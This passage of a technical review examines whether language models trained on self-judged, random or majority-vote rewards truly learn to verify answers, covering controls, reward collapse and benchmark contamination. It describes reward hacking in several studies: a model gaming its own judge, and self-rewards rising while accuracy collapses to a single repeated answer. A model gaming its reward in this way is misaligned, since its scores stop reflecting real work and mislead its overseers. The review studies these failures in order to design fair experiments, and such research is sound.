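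The gain also depends on the prompt. Mao and colleagues trained a later checkpoint, which scored 20.5% before training, on questions made of random tokens. When they kept the surrounding instruction to solve a maths problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line, the best of 32 runs finished at 68.5% on real problems. When the whole prompt was random tokens, every evaluation in 32 runs was between 14.5% and 23%. The weights changed by similar amounts in both conditions, so a lack of training doesn't explain the second result.

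Neither condition included a maths problem to solve, so the model is unlikely to have learned new mathematics in the successful runs. The instruction probably made the model produce maths-like answers, and random updates then changed how it wrote them. It may have learned to finish sooner, since answers were cut off at 96 tokens. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the model may only have learned a better way of producing answers it could already reach. They also cite Clay and colleagues (2026), who found that random rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math when the training prompts were maths problems but had little effect on its MATH score when the prompts were ordinary chatbot conversations.

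### How noise can raise a score

The most important theoretical result from Mao and colleagues is that a coin-toss reward carries no information about correctness. If R is the reward, C is whether the answer is right, X is the question and H is everything that has happened in training so far, then

$$I(R; C \mid H, X) = 0.$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which is zero when knowing one quantity doesn't help predict the other. The result follows because the coin toss doesn't depend on the answer.

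They also prove that replacing the answer key wouldn't change the training. If two runs have the same random draws but different answer keys, neither uses its key, so their first answers, rewards and updates are identical, and so are all later steps. This second result also holds for confidence rewards and majority votes, which don't use the key either. Unlike a coin toss, a self-reward depends on the answer, but it may or may not track correctness.

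Random rewards can still improve a model. Mao and colleagues show that the average update from random rewards is zero before clipping and other adjustments, but individual updates aren't. Each one makes some of the model's own answers more likely and others less likely, which shifts the model among behaviours it already has. Only some runs drift towards a useful behaviour.

They measure accuracy with greedy decoding, which could magnify this drift. Suppose a model has a 45% chance of starting an answer in a way that works and a 55% chance of starting in a way that fails. Greedy decoding picks the more likely start, so it always fails. If random updates raise the chance of a working start to 51%, greedy decoding always succeeds, although the model has hardly changed. This example is simplified, but it shows how a small random shift could produce a very large gain in a few runs.

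### Three stages of training

Mao and colleagues repeated the comparison at 37 points in OLMo-2's training, now letting each checkpoint write new answers as it learned. They used four runs per checkpoint with true labels and eight with random rewards. They describe three stages:

| Stage | Example checkpoint | Mean gain, true labels (points) | Mean gain, random rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
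| Dormant | Early pre-training | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Receptive | End of pre-training | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Autodidactic | Start of mid-training | Large | 26.8 |

They interpret the stages as the growth of an ability that the model has but doesn't yet use. In the dormant stage, training has little to bring out. In the receptive stage, the model needs to be told which answers are right in order to improve, and in the autodidactic ("self-taught") stage it can improve without being told.

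Despite its name, the last stage is not very stable. The 26.8-point average gain comes from eight random-reward runs. Four of them finished between 59.0% and 77.5%, and the other four added little or nothing to that average. Across the 12 mid-training checkpoints, the mean gain from random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three. Mid-training also introduced material resembling grade-school maths problems, so the change may reflect familiarity with this type of question more than a general stage of development. The stages appeared in a similar order on code and fact-lookup tasks, but at different times. A smaller model, SmolLM2-1.7B, never reached the third stage.

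These results also show that random rewards can work on OLMo at some checkpoints, on some tasks and in some runs, so the claim that they don't work on OLMo needs qualifying. Researchers who run only one experiment per model could easily miss this, or mistake a lucky run for a general effect.

### What beating a coin toss establishes

If a self-reward does no better than a random one, the experiment gives no evidence that the model verifies its answers. The model may still be able to check them, but something else could have produced the gain. This is a risk with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where a self-reward could add 20 points to the MATH-500 score and still do no better than a random reward.

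A tie between self-reward and random reward is harder to interpret when both runs have reached the same ceiling. If better formatting and more code already solve most of the problems that the model can solve, checking answers can add little to the score. If a run trained on true labels scores well above the random-reward run, a better reward could have raised the score.

A reward must beat a random one to show that it contributed something, but this isn't enough to show verification. In the first experiment by Shao and colleagues, the wrong-label reward beat the random reward by 2.7 points, even though it doesn't verify that answers are correct. The majority-vote reward beat the random reward by 5.7 points, but it can do this by strengthening answers the model already prefers, which makes it a stronger control than the random reward. A confidence reward might win because it favours short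 answers, or answers that don't repeat themselves.

The size of the advantage is also a poor measure of how well a model checks answers. *Checking the Checkers* describes an experiment in which Lv and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on true rewards but reversed them for some questions. With rewards reversed on 40% of the questions, the model still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without any reversals. At 50%, the reward was uninformative on average and the model didn't learn. A weak signal can therefore produce almost the full gain, so an excellent verifier may look only slightly better than a poor one.

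Shao and colleagues now recommend spurious rewards as a routine diagnostic control, together with tests on several model families. *TR-ICRL* (2026) gives a model feedback in the prompt, based on a majority vote, without changing its weights. On Qwen2.5-7B, spurious feedback gave lower accuracy than majority-based feedback but higher accuracy than no feedback. If the paper had compared majority-based feedback only with no feedback, all of the improvement would have seemed to come from the vote. The paper suggests that being told an answer is wrong can help the model reconsider on hard questions.

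### Building a fair control

Accepting answers by coin toss may be a poor match for the self-reward under test. Suppose a model judges ten answers to each of 100 questions, accepting all ten on 60 questions and five out of ten on the other 40, or 80% overall. Under GRPO, the 60 questions with unanimous verdicts have no effect on the weights, so the model learns from only 40% of the questions. If each answer were instead accepted at random with 80% probability, only about 11% of questions would have unanimous verdicts, and the control would learn from more than twice as many questions. Any difference between the two runs could come from the number of questions that produce updates.

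Shuffling the model's own rewards solves the problem. The control uses the same scores as the real run but assigns them at random to the answers within each group. The number of rewards, their average and their variance all stay the same, and only the connection between an answer and its reward disappears. If $A_1, \dots, A_G$ are the scores in a group, each answer's expected score after shuffling is

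$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} A_j = 0,$$

so no answer has an advantage on average. This also works for confidence rewards, which can take any value.

Shuffling rewards among the answers to each question still lets the model learn most from the questions on which its judgements are divided, and these may be the most useful ones. Shuffling whole sets of rewards between questions as well would remove any benefit from this. If the first control does better than the second, the self-reward is helping by selecting questions, even if it can't select answers. Another control shuffles rewards only among answers of similar length and format. If the self-reward beats this control, its advantage can't come from length or format alone.

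The match will also weaken over time, because the two models will start to write different answers and the judge may accept more from one than from the other. One solution is to record how many rewards each group received in the real run and use the same numbers in the control. Another is to borrow the fixed-answer design of Mao and colleagues and train two copies of a model on the same stored answers, one with the real self-rewards and the other with shuffled ones. This makes the comparison clean, but it doesn't capture what happens when a model trains on its own changing answers.

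The random-reward runs by Shao and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Mao and colleagues all use independent coin tosses, not shuffled self-rewards. They show how noisy rewards can affect training, but they are not a matched control for any particular self-reward.

It would also be useful to reverse the self-reward, so that the model's "no" earns the reward instead of its "yes". If these judgements contain real information, the swap should lower accuracy or at least remove the gain. If accuracy rises as much as it did with the original reward, the judgements probably aren't responsible. The wrong-label reward can't replace this test, because it favours one particular wrong answer and gives nothing to the others.

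The two runs should differ only in the reward, with the same number of updates, the same prompts and the same effort spent on choosing settings. In their comparison across checkpoints, Mao and colleagues added a term tied to a reference model in the random-reward runs but not in the true-label ones, so the reward wasn't the only difference.

Results vary so much between runs that one or two seeds aren't enough. If random rewards produce a large gain in half of all runs, a single control run will miss it half the time. Even after eight runs without a success, the true success rate could be as high as 37%, according to the 95% interval that Mao and colleagues report. Researchers should therefore decide on the number of runs in advance, use the same number for each reward and publish every result alongside the mean. Picking the best run by its test score uses the answer key, even if training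 never did.

The choice of model matters as much as the number of runs. Qwen2.5-Math-7B is a poor choice on its own because random rewards already help it so much. A model that doesn't improve even with true labels is also a poor choice, since a good self-reward would fail too. The OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of pre-training could be far more useful. True labels raised its arithmetic score by 79.5 points and random rewards by 4.3, which leaves a gap of about 75 points in which a self-reward could outperform random rewards. But the checkpoint started at 2.5%, and a model that is almost always wrong may be unable to judge its own answers. Testing several checkpoints and at least one other model family would show whether a self-reward starts to work before random rewards do.

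## Self-judgement against majority vote and true labels

Majority voting is the most important control for a self-judge because it assigns rewards without checking whether any answer is right. It only compares final answers, so the rewards would be the same if the reasoning were deleted and each distinct answer were replaced with a code letter. Training on votes can still sharpen a model, fix its formatting and strengthen whatever habits go with its common answers. If a model trained on its own "yes" and "no" verdicts does no better than one trained on votes, the verdicts may have worked in the same way. Training on true labels shows how much more an error-free judge could have added.

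### Four training arms and a missing fifth

Gao (2026), in *What Does “True Minus Random” Estimate?*, compares four versions, or arms, of the same model. One stays frozen, and the others train on coin tosses, majority votes or true labels. Their accuracies are $a_F$, $a_R$, $a_S$ and $a_T$ (the S is for "spurious", Gao's term for the vote), and the total gain splits into three parts:

$$a_T - a_F = (a_T - a_S) + (a_S - a_R) + (a_R - a_F).$$

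This holds for any four numbers, because the middle terms cancel. Gao interprets the first part as what a real verifier adds, the second as elicitation by the vote, and the third as the effect of noise. The usual comparison of true labels with random rewards combines the first two parts.

Gao estimated the three parts in a simulator where a single number, the prior strength, sets how often the model's most common answer is right.

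| Prior strength | Frozen accuracy | Random minus frozen (points) | Vote minus random (points) | True labels minus vote (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 16.9% | −0.3 | −7.6 | +26.9 |
| 0.80 | 76.2% | −0.2 | +11.6 | +0.7 |

When a model has a strong prior, rewarding agreement with the majority vote achieves about 95% of the gain that true labels have over random rewards. Majority-vote rewards harm a model with a weak prior, leaving it worse off than random rewards do. The gap between true labels and random rewards therefore measures different things in different models.

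Gao's formula for splitting a gain into its sources is more useful than the simulator's numbers, which come from a single-author preprint. Random rewards do almost nothing in the simulator, but they added 21.4 points to Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 score in the experiment by Shao and colleagues. The formula splits that experiment's 29.1-point gain from true labels into 21.4 points from random rewards, another 5.7 from the majority vote and another 2.0 from the labels. The simulator reduces each problem to one number, so it can't represent changes in a model's writing habits, which seem to be much of what random rewards change in real models. Its results are also somewhat inconsistent, since the vote lowered accuracy at prior strengths of 0.20 and 0.35 but had almost no effect at 0.25 in a separate pilot.

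Gao's first check on a real model involved no training. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered 24 GSM8K problems six times each. A single answer was right 35.4% of the time, the majority vote was right on 45.8% of the problems, and at least one of the six answers was right on 70.8%. The last figure is pass@6, which training on true labels would not necessarily reach. The vote's advantage over a single answer is two or three problems.

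Gao also ran GRPO on two small models for 80 steps and tested them on 50 problems. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct scored 44% when frozen, 44% with random rewards, 48% with majority votes and 58% with true labels. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct scored 50%, 48%, 46% and 52% in the same conditions. Compared with random rewards, voting changed the scores by +4 and −2 points, which Gao takes as confirmation that it helps models with strong priors and hurts those with weak ones. But a difference of 2 points is one problem, and the model with the supposedly weaker prior had the higher starting score.

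None of the four arms trains on the model's own judgement. Adding one, with accuracy $a_J$, splits the gap between true labels and the vote in two:

$$a_T - a_S = (a_J - a_S) + (a_T - a_J).$$

The first difference is how much self-judgement improves on majority vote, and the second is how far it still falls short of true labels. Together they make up the gap between majority vote and true labels. In Gao's strong-prior case that gap is only 0.7 points, which is too small to measure in an ordinary experiment. In the weak-prior case it is 26.9 points.

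Average accuracy can still fail to show that a judge is good. When the model's most common answer is already right, the 80/20 verifier from the theory section improves the model more slowly than the vote does. Only the verifier helps when that answer is wrong, but in the worked example the vote still gives higher average accuracy after two updates if the most common answer is right on more than about 82% of the questions. The comparison therefore has to separate questions by whether the model's most common answer is right.

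### How far voting gets before it collapses

Majority voting is hard to beat early in training. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on either majority votes or true labels, using three sets of problems, and averaged its accuracy over three separate contest tests. With the 12,000 MATH training problems or 919 older AIME problems, training on votes reached about the same peak accuracy as training on true labels. With the 17,398 problems of DAPO, a harder set drawn mainly from a competition-training website, it reached about 75% of the final performance with true labels. At its peak, training on votes roughly doubled the model's starting accuracy with all three sets, so a self-judge that doubles a model's score may be no better than majority voting.

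They also took the votes only once, from the untrained model, and kept those labels throughout training. Accuracy was about as good as with fresh votes, and training was more stable. Since the labels were fixed, the gain didn't depend on the model becoming a better judge as it learned.

He and colleagues saw a similar pattern with a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base. On DAPO, training on majority votes at first matched or beat training on true labels. Later, the self-assigned reward kept rising while test accuracy and the share of correct rewards fell. They tried different sampling temperatures, batch sizes, drift penalties and numbers of samples across five intrinsic rewards, and nearly every setting eventually failed. Their most stable combination lasted about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the problems.

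The rewards failed in different ways. When the reward was the probability of the whole answer, the model wrote very short answers, because every extra token lowers that probability. Two rewards that were averaged over tokens made the model repeat itself, because repeated text is easy to predict. The voting and self-certainty rewards degraded more slowly.

*Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) tracked a copy of the same model trained on majority votes until it answered "1" to nearly everything. Its average reward rose from 1.354 to 1.996 while its accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4%, which is about how often the true answer is 1. When the updates skipped the final-answer tokens, accuracy stayed close to that of true-label training. Skipping them meant that the vote could reinforce the reasoning that led to a popular answer but not the habit of writing that answer.

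The length of training can seriously distort any comparison, because almost any self-judge will look good beside a majority vote that has collapsed. Shafayat et al. suggest stopping at the peak and show that 1% of DAPO is enough to find it, but those 170 or so problems need an answer key. A fair experiment would apply the same stopping rule to every arm and publish the full training curves.

Whether training collapses also depends on the number of training problems. He and colleagues trained for 600 steps on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems. Runs with 32 or 128 problems were stable, and those with 512 or more collapsed. When they repeated the smaller sizes with three seeds, runs with 32 problems never collapsed and runs with 512 always did. Shafayat and colleagues, who trained on the 30 problems of AIME 2024, offer a plausible explanation. On a small set, the model's samples soon agree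 on every problem, so the reward no longer distinguishes between them and learning nearly stops. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the samples disagree, and the model can easily make them agree by giving the same answer to every problem.

A model trained on a small set can still lose accuracy if the votes are wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a run in which Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct trained on the 2025 AIME. Almost all of its vote labels were wrong. Agreement among its samples approached 100%, and its accuracy fell to zero.

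### Wrong votes can improve other problems

He and colleagues also tested how training on majority votes that are nearly all wrong affects accuracy on other problems. They chose 32 DAPO problems on which the untrained model's most common answer was wrong and made up more than 40% of its samples. During training, each vote used eight new samples. One or two votes matched the true answer in a few early steps, and none did after step 100. Accuracy still rose on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which were not used in training.

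This result is a strong reason not to treat transfer as evidence of verification. The reward favoured wrong answers on nearly every training problem, yet the model still improved on separate tests. If a self-judge had produced the same improvement, readers could easily have credited its judgement. The training may have fixed the format of the model's answers or strengthened preferences that happened to be right on the test problems. A run with coin-toss rewards on the same 32 problems would have helped to narrow down the cause, but the experiment didn't include one.

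Their single-problem experiments, described earlier, need similar care. Only 3 of 25 greedy answers flipped. The two that flipped to right were for the same two test problems that improved after training on other problems, so these problems may have been unusually easy to correct.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) explains how wrong votes could help. The researchers compared the weight updates that votes and true labels would produce from the same set of answers. In batches of 64 to 128 questions, less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to a question came from that question's own reward, and the rest came from the other questions. In the first training batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions. The researchers estimated that the full vote-based update would still raise the chance of a right answer on 82% of those questions.

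This works because correct rewards push the weights partly in a shared direction, while wrong votes push them in unrelated directions. Over 256 questions, a fully shared push would grow 256-fold, but unrelated errors would grow only about 16-fold, the square root of 256. In these experiments, the updates from true labels shared only a small component, but at this batch size it was enough to outweigh the errors.

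They tested the explanation by corrupting the true labels and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the true-label update, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are unrelated. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the estimated cosine for the expected update was still about 1. When they flipped the same share by length, rejecting the longest right answers and accepting the shortest wrong ones, the cosine dropped to 0.29. When they flipped 31% this way, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true-label direction.

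Vote training also helped on problems outside the training set. Of the 134 hardest problems in MATH-500, 66 had a wrong majority answer before training. After 20 steps of vote training on other problems, 13 of those 66 had a correct majority answer, about three times as many as resampling the unchanged model would correct by chance. Across all of MATH-500, training on true labels raised the accuracy of the majority answer from 74.7% to 84.5%, while vote training raised it to 77.2%. The training runs covered only one model, with two runs per reward, so the share of wrong majority answers that training corrects may differ elsewhere.

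According to the theory section, sharpening should lower accuracy when the model's most common answer is wrong. This applies best to questions on which the model is rewarded repeatedly during training, as in the 2025 AIME run. On questions outside the training set, or in a large and varied batch, majority-vote training can raise accuracy even when the most common answer is wrong. To show that a model verifies its answers, training on its own judgements must therefore correct more of these wrong answers than majority-vote training does.

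A self-judge may fail to outperform majority vote even if it can check answers. A judge that prefers long or confident solutions makes the same kind of mistake on every question, and those mistakes add up. Wilson and colleagues found that self-certainty and a separately trained reward model deviated further from the true-label direction than majority voting did. A self-judge could have better information about individual answers than the vote provides and still train the model less well, so researchers need to examine its errors before concluding from a worse result that it can't check answers.

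They also found that votes fixed before training reproduced far less of the true-label update than fresh votes did. This is hard to reconcile with the good results that Shafayat and colleagues got from fixed votes, although they measured final accuracy rather than updates. Until someone explains the difference, experiments should compare a self-judge that changes during training with fresh votes, and a frozen one with fixed votes.

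### Self-verification in Countdown

He et al. tested prompted self-judgement on Countdown number puzzles. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base on 4,000 puzzles and kept 1,000 for validation. After the model wrote an expression, they prompted it to judge whether the expression was correct and used its verdict as the reward. For comparison, they trained the same models with an entropy-based confidence reward and with a reward from an oracle, a program that calculates whether the expression reaches the target.

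Both models reached higher validation accuracy with self-verification than with the confidence reward. The accuracy of their verdicts fell until around step 200, then recovered and settled above 50%, while the share of truly correct expressions kept rising. The paper interprets the dip as the model trying to exploit its own judge, and the recovery as a sign that it was really learning to solve the puzzles.

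The steady rise in correct expressions supports the second half of that interpretation. The recovery in verdict accuracy is weaker evidence, because verdict accuracy depends on how often the solver is right. A judge that accepts every answer is right exactly as often as the solver, so if the solver improves from 20% to 60%, the judge's accuracy rises by the same amount without the judge learning to check anything. Reporting separately how often the judge accepts right answers and how often it accepts wrong ones would avoid this problem.

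The wording of the verification prompt also mattered. He and colleagues tried two prompts, and the smaller base model learned with only one of them. Qwen3-1.7B, the version trained to follow instructions, improved with both, from just over 60% to more than 80%. A poor prompt can therefore make a self-judge fail even when the model is able to check answers. Picking whichever of several prompts gives the best test score can make the self-judge look better than it is, because the answer key is then used to choose the reward. Researchers could avoid both problems by choosing the prompt on a separate set of puzzles before training.

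The experiment lacked several controls that would show why self-verification worked:

- a coin-toss reward, or the model's own verdicts shuffled among its answers
- a majority-vote reward
- a reward for putting an answer in the right format

The confidence reward can't replace these. It was one of the two rewards that led to repetition in the DAPO runs, so it is a weak baseline. Format repair is also a serious possibility with base models, which haven't had instruction training. The result shows that a model's own verdicts can train it well when checking is easy, but it doesn't show how much of the gain came from checking.

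Majority voting also works poorly on Countdown because a puzzle can have several right answers. To make 12 from 2, 4 and 6, a model can write 2 + 4 + 6 or 6 × 4 ÷ 2, but a vote over expressions would reward only the more common one. A self-judge could then beat the vote just by accepting both. Puzzles with a single right answer give a fairer comparison.

### Self-judgement on logic puzzles

*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (Qi, Baby and colleagues, 2026) uses Knights and Knaves puzzles, in which some people always tell the truth, the others always lie, and the solver must work out who is who from their statements. A program generates each puzzle with exactly one solution, and adding people makes the puzzle harder.

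The experiments mainly used Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google. The model wrote several solutions to each puzzle and judged each one several times. A solution counted as good if the share of "correct" verdicts reached a threshold, and as bad if the share of "incorrect" verdicts reached the same threshold. Other solutions were left out. The model was then trained with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers to make the better ones relatively more likely. In a second version, the model revised rejected solutions after feedback from its own judge, and each training pair matched a rejected solution with an accepted revision. A third version used true labels. The Gemma models trained on puzzles with two or three people and were tested on puzzles with two to eight.

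| Model | Before training | Self-judged solutions | Self-judged revisions | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.3% | 19.4% | 19.4% | 30.6% |

Qi and colleagues report that the largest Gemma model reached 98.5% of oracle performance, meaning its score with true labels, but the model would have reached 89% without any training. Self-judged revision raised its score by 5.3 points and true labels raised it by 6.1, so self-judgement delivered about 87% of the gain from true labels. For Qwen, it delivered only about 16%.

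The Gemma figures for self-judged solutions are also slightly inflated, because they come from the best of four thresholds. With the strictest threshold, the 12B model didn't improve at all. The 4B model reached 44.1% when the process was repeated for three rounds, and 44.8% when it moved from easier to harder puzzles. Using true labels instead of self-judgement in the last round raised it to about 53%, so the model could have improved a good deal more than it did with self-judgement alone.

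This experiment also lacks a majority-vote control, in which the model would be trained to prefer its most common solution, although these puzzles suit that control well. Qi and colleagues use "majority voting" to mean a vote among repeated verdicts on one solution, not a vote among solutions. Without the control, the 4B model's rise from 31.0% to 40.7% could reflect either real checking or a preference for solutions that it already tended to write.

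They favour the second explanation, partly because pass@1 rose while pass@32 hardly changed. But a good verifier can produce the same pattern. If a right answer's share of samples rises from 0.30 to 0.59, pass@1 almost doubles, while pass@32 stays very close to 100%. A flat pass@32 suggests the model didn't learn to solve many new puzzles, but it is little evidence of whether checking helped the model choose among answers it could already reach.

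The revision method needs its own control. A model told that its answer is wrong gets a second attempt, which may be better regardless of how the judge reached its verdict. Telling the model that randomly chosen answers are wrong, with the same number of revisions, would show how much the second attempt contributes. Revision can also hurt small models, which Qi and colleagues found often changed right solutions into wrong ones. The smallest, the 1B model, gained nothing from the method.

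Self-judgement was also less effective on general reasoning problems. After training on 20,000 problems from OpenThoughts3, the 4B model's score rose by 1.6 points on MATH500 and 2.9 on word problems that involve tables. OpenThoughts3 includes proofs and other problems whose answers a program can't check, so no model was trained on true labels for comparison. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether poor judgement or the choice of problems limited the gain.

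### Over-rewarding and under-rewarding

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) divides a self-judge's mistakes into over-reward, where an answer earns more than it should, and under-reward, where it earns less. The balance ratio is the average under-reward divided by the average over-reward. If the judge were equally likely to misjudge right and wrong answers, this ratio would be $p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is the model's accuracy. A lower ratio means the errors lean towards over-reward.

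*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* describes a loop in which a confidently wrong model rewards its own mistakes. The paper's summary for ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, attributes this loop to noisy rewards, rewards too closely tied to the model's own predictions, and an imbalance between the two kinds of error.

The balance ratio can mislead if it combines different kinds of questions. In the 100-question example from the theory section, the vote is right on 60 questions. On each of the other 40, the right answer has a share of 0.3 and the winning wrong answer a share of 0.5. The ratio on those 40 is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6, compared with 0.43 for even-handed errors, so the vote seems to lean towards under-reward. Over the whole test, the ratio is still 0.6 because the vote makes no errors on the other 60 questions, but the value for even-handed errors rises to 0.72, so the same vote seems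 to lean towards over-reward. It's safer to report both kinds of error separately for questions where the most common answer is right and questions where it is wrong.

GRPO can make over-reward worse when agreement is weak. If a share f of the answers in a group earn a reward of 1, dividing by the standard deviation gives each of them a score of

$$\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}.$$

When half the answers in a group are rewarded, each rewarded answer gets an advantage of +1. When an eighth are rewarded, each gets about +2.65. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) warns that on hard questions, where the answers are scattered, this gives a few samples of a wrong answer too much influence. Its remedy is to withhold positive rewards unless one answer is clearly ahead. The same effect complicates a comparison between judge and vote, because a strict judge accepts fewer answers and so reinforces each one more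 strongly. Matching the number of rewards the judge and the vote give in each group would prevent this effect of strictness from being mistaken for skill at judging.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* proposes estimating rewards with an ensemble of models and choosing training examples by how much the models disagree. This may well make training more reliable, but a gain wouldn't show that any one model can check its own work, because some of the useful information may come from the other models.

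### Problems with a wrong favourite

The most informative problems are those where the model's most common answer is wrong but it sometimes gives the right one. Only on these problems would a working self-judge reward a right answer that majority voting rejects.

Finding these problems requires an answer key and many samples from the untrained model, but training doesn't have to use the key. It helps to draw two separate batches, for example 64 samples to choose the problems and another 64 to measure the model's starting performance. On some problems, the model's most common answer will be wrong in the first batch only by chance, and the model will seem to improve on them when sampled again, even without training. Measuring the starting performance on the second batch keeps this false improvement out of the results.

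Half of the chosen problems should be held out of training, so that any gain on them has to come from what the model learned on other problems. In the experiment by Wilson and colleagues, training on majority votes fixed 13 of 66 held-out problems, so the self-judge has to beat a similar rate rather than zero.

On the half used in training, the reward acts on the problem itself, and voting and checking should have opposite effects. That contrast could vanish in a large batch, where each question's own reward has little influence, but training repeatedly on a small set of problems should make it visible. If the right answer then gains share under self-judgement and loses share under the vote, the verdicts probably contain information that the vote lacks, and shuffling them should remove the gain. If the right answer loses share under both rewards, the judge probably favors the same answers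 as the solver.

Researchers should also count how often the judge and the vote disagree. Apart from chance, the two runs can differ only because of answers that the judge and the vote reward differently. If the judge approves nearly every popular wrong answer, the runs will have similar results, and more training won't make the comparison more informative. Problems where the most common answer is right still matter, because they show whether the judge does harm. If training with the judge corrects the most common answer on 20 problems but makes it wrong on 30 others, the model has become worse.

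The test also needs enough problems. If the vote repairs 13 of 66, a self-judge would have to repair about 23 for the difference to be unlikely to come from luck, even if training runs did not vary. Detecting a smaller advantage would take several hundred problems and repeated runs. None of the training studies described here compares self-judgement with the vote on such a set, although Countdown or Knights and Knaves could easily supply one.

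## Unseen test problems and fair baselines

Any comparison of rewards can mislead if the model saw the test problems during pretraining, or if the test understates what the model could do before training. New problems rule out memorized answers but don't correct a starting score that is too low, so an experiment also needs a fair baseline.

### Completing half a problem

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Mingqi Wu, Zhihao Zhang and colleagues tested for memorized problems by giving each model the first 40%, 60% or 80% of a problem and letting it continue with greedy decoding. They counted how often the model reproduced the missing text exactly, and how often its continuation contained the right answer to the original problem.

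When given only "For how many positive integers n > 1 is", Qwen2.5-7B completed it as a question about when 2²⁴ is a perfect nth power, and correctly answered 7. The opening gives no hint of 2²⁴, so the model's training data almost certainly included the problem.

The table gives the results when the models saw 60% of each problem, with Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on the full problems for comparison.

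| Test | Llama3.1-8B rebuilds the text | Qwen2.5-Math-7B rebuilds the text | Qwen2.5-Math-7B answers correctly | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, full problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 3.8% | 54.6% | 53.6% | 72.2% |
| AMC | 0% | 42.2% | 43.4% | 53.0% |
| AIME 2024 | 0% | 20.0% | 13.3% | 13.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 16.7% |
| LiveMathBench (May 2025) | 0% | 0% | 2.0% | 7.0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved four of the 30 AIME 2024 problems whether it was given each problem in full or only the first 40%. On the two tests from 2025, which came out after the model, it could no longer reconstruct the missing text of the problems.

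Wu's team also compare Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered 53.6% of the shortened MATH-500 problems correctly, with Llama3.1-8B, which answered 2.4%. The comparison is weak because Llama3.1-8B solved only 1.6% of the full problems in the same setting. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct is a better baseline. It solved 43.6% of the full problems and 15.0% of the shortened ones. It therefore kept about a third of its score, while Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept about three-quarters. Evidently, a model can guess some answers without having seen the problem before.

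How much of each problem the model is shown also affects the result. Given the first 80% of the text, Llama3.1-8B reproduced the rest for 10% of the AIME 2025 problems, which it can't have memorized. Contest problems often end in stock phrases, so the last fifth may be easy to guess.

A low score doesn't prove that a test is clean. Given the first 60% of each problem, Qwen3-14B-Base reproduced the rest for 43.6% of MATH-500, but the instruction-tuned version did so for only 7.4%. Instruction tuning may make the model less likely to continue the text even if it still remembers the problems, so it's safer to test the base version. Exact matching also misses problems that the model saw paraphrased or in another language. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) describes the same test before and after training on wrong rewards, and finds less evidence of recalled answers in Qwen3-8B than in Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

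### Arithmetic from a random generator

To get problems that no model could have memorized, Wu's team wrote a program that generates arithmetic expressions. It starts with whole numbers from 0 to 100 and with fractions, squares and cubes made from them. Joining two of these by addition, subtraction, multiplication or division gives a one-step problem. A five-step problem joins two shorter expressions that have four steps between them. The dataset, RandomCalculation, has 1,000 problems for each length from one to 20 steps. One five-step problem is

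$$45^2 - \frac{94}{6} \Big/ \left(\frac{76}{4} \Big/ \frac{19}{5} - 35^3\right) + 81^2 \approx 8586.000365.$$

Some of the one-step problems are probably on the web, since there are only 40,804 ways to combine two whole numbers in this range. Expressions with five or ten steps are almost certainly new.

Exact answers with this many decimals are so rare that a reward of 1 or 0 would give the model almost nothing to learn from. Wu's team therefore gave partial credit. For an answer *a* and a true value *b*, with ε a tiny number that prevents division by zero, the reward is

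$$r = 1 - 0.5\min(|a-b|,\,1) - 0.5\min\!\left(\frac{|a-b|}{|b|+\epsilon},\,1\right).$$

In the example, a model that leaves out the whole middle term and answers 8,586 scores 0.9998. An answer that is off by 100 still scores about 0.49.

Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on 700 five-step problems and, separately, on 700 ten-step problems, with another 300 of each kept for validation. With correct rewards, its average reward rose steadily and passed the best reward the untrained model got in 16 attempts. Coin-toss rewards and wrong labels produced small, unstable gains at most, and these faded on the ten-step problems. Inverted rewards, which are highest for the worst answers, quickly ruined the model's performance. Llama3.1-8B-Instruct showed a similar pattern, except that even correct rewards didn't raise its average above the untrained model's best of 16.

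On MATH-500, the same team found that coin-toss rewards and wrong labels did raise Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score. They conclude that spurious rewards work there mainly because of contamination. They argue that if the model's strong math skills were the reason, the same rewards should also have worked on the new problems.

That argument assumes the two tests differ only in contamination. But long decimal arithmetic is a different skill from contest mathematics, and a model that is very good at one may have little unused ability in the other. The scoring also changed, from the share of right answers to an average reward with partial credit. New contest-style problems about as hard as those in MATH-500 would have been a closer match.

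Wu's team also compared the wording of the model's answers before and after training. With random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on ten-step arithmetic, on a scale from 0 to 1. They interpret the high overlap as a sign of recall. But correct rewards gave a similar contrast, 0.56 and 0.19, so most of the difference seems to come from the type of problem. In a long calculation, one changed digit alters every number after it, which lowers the overlap.

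None of these runs used a self-reward, so they don't show whether one would work on RandomCalculation. Majority voting would be awkward there, because answers with many decimals rarely match unless the program rounds them.

### Three sources of new problems

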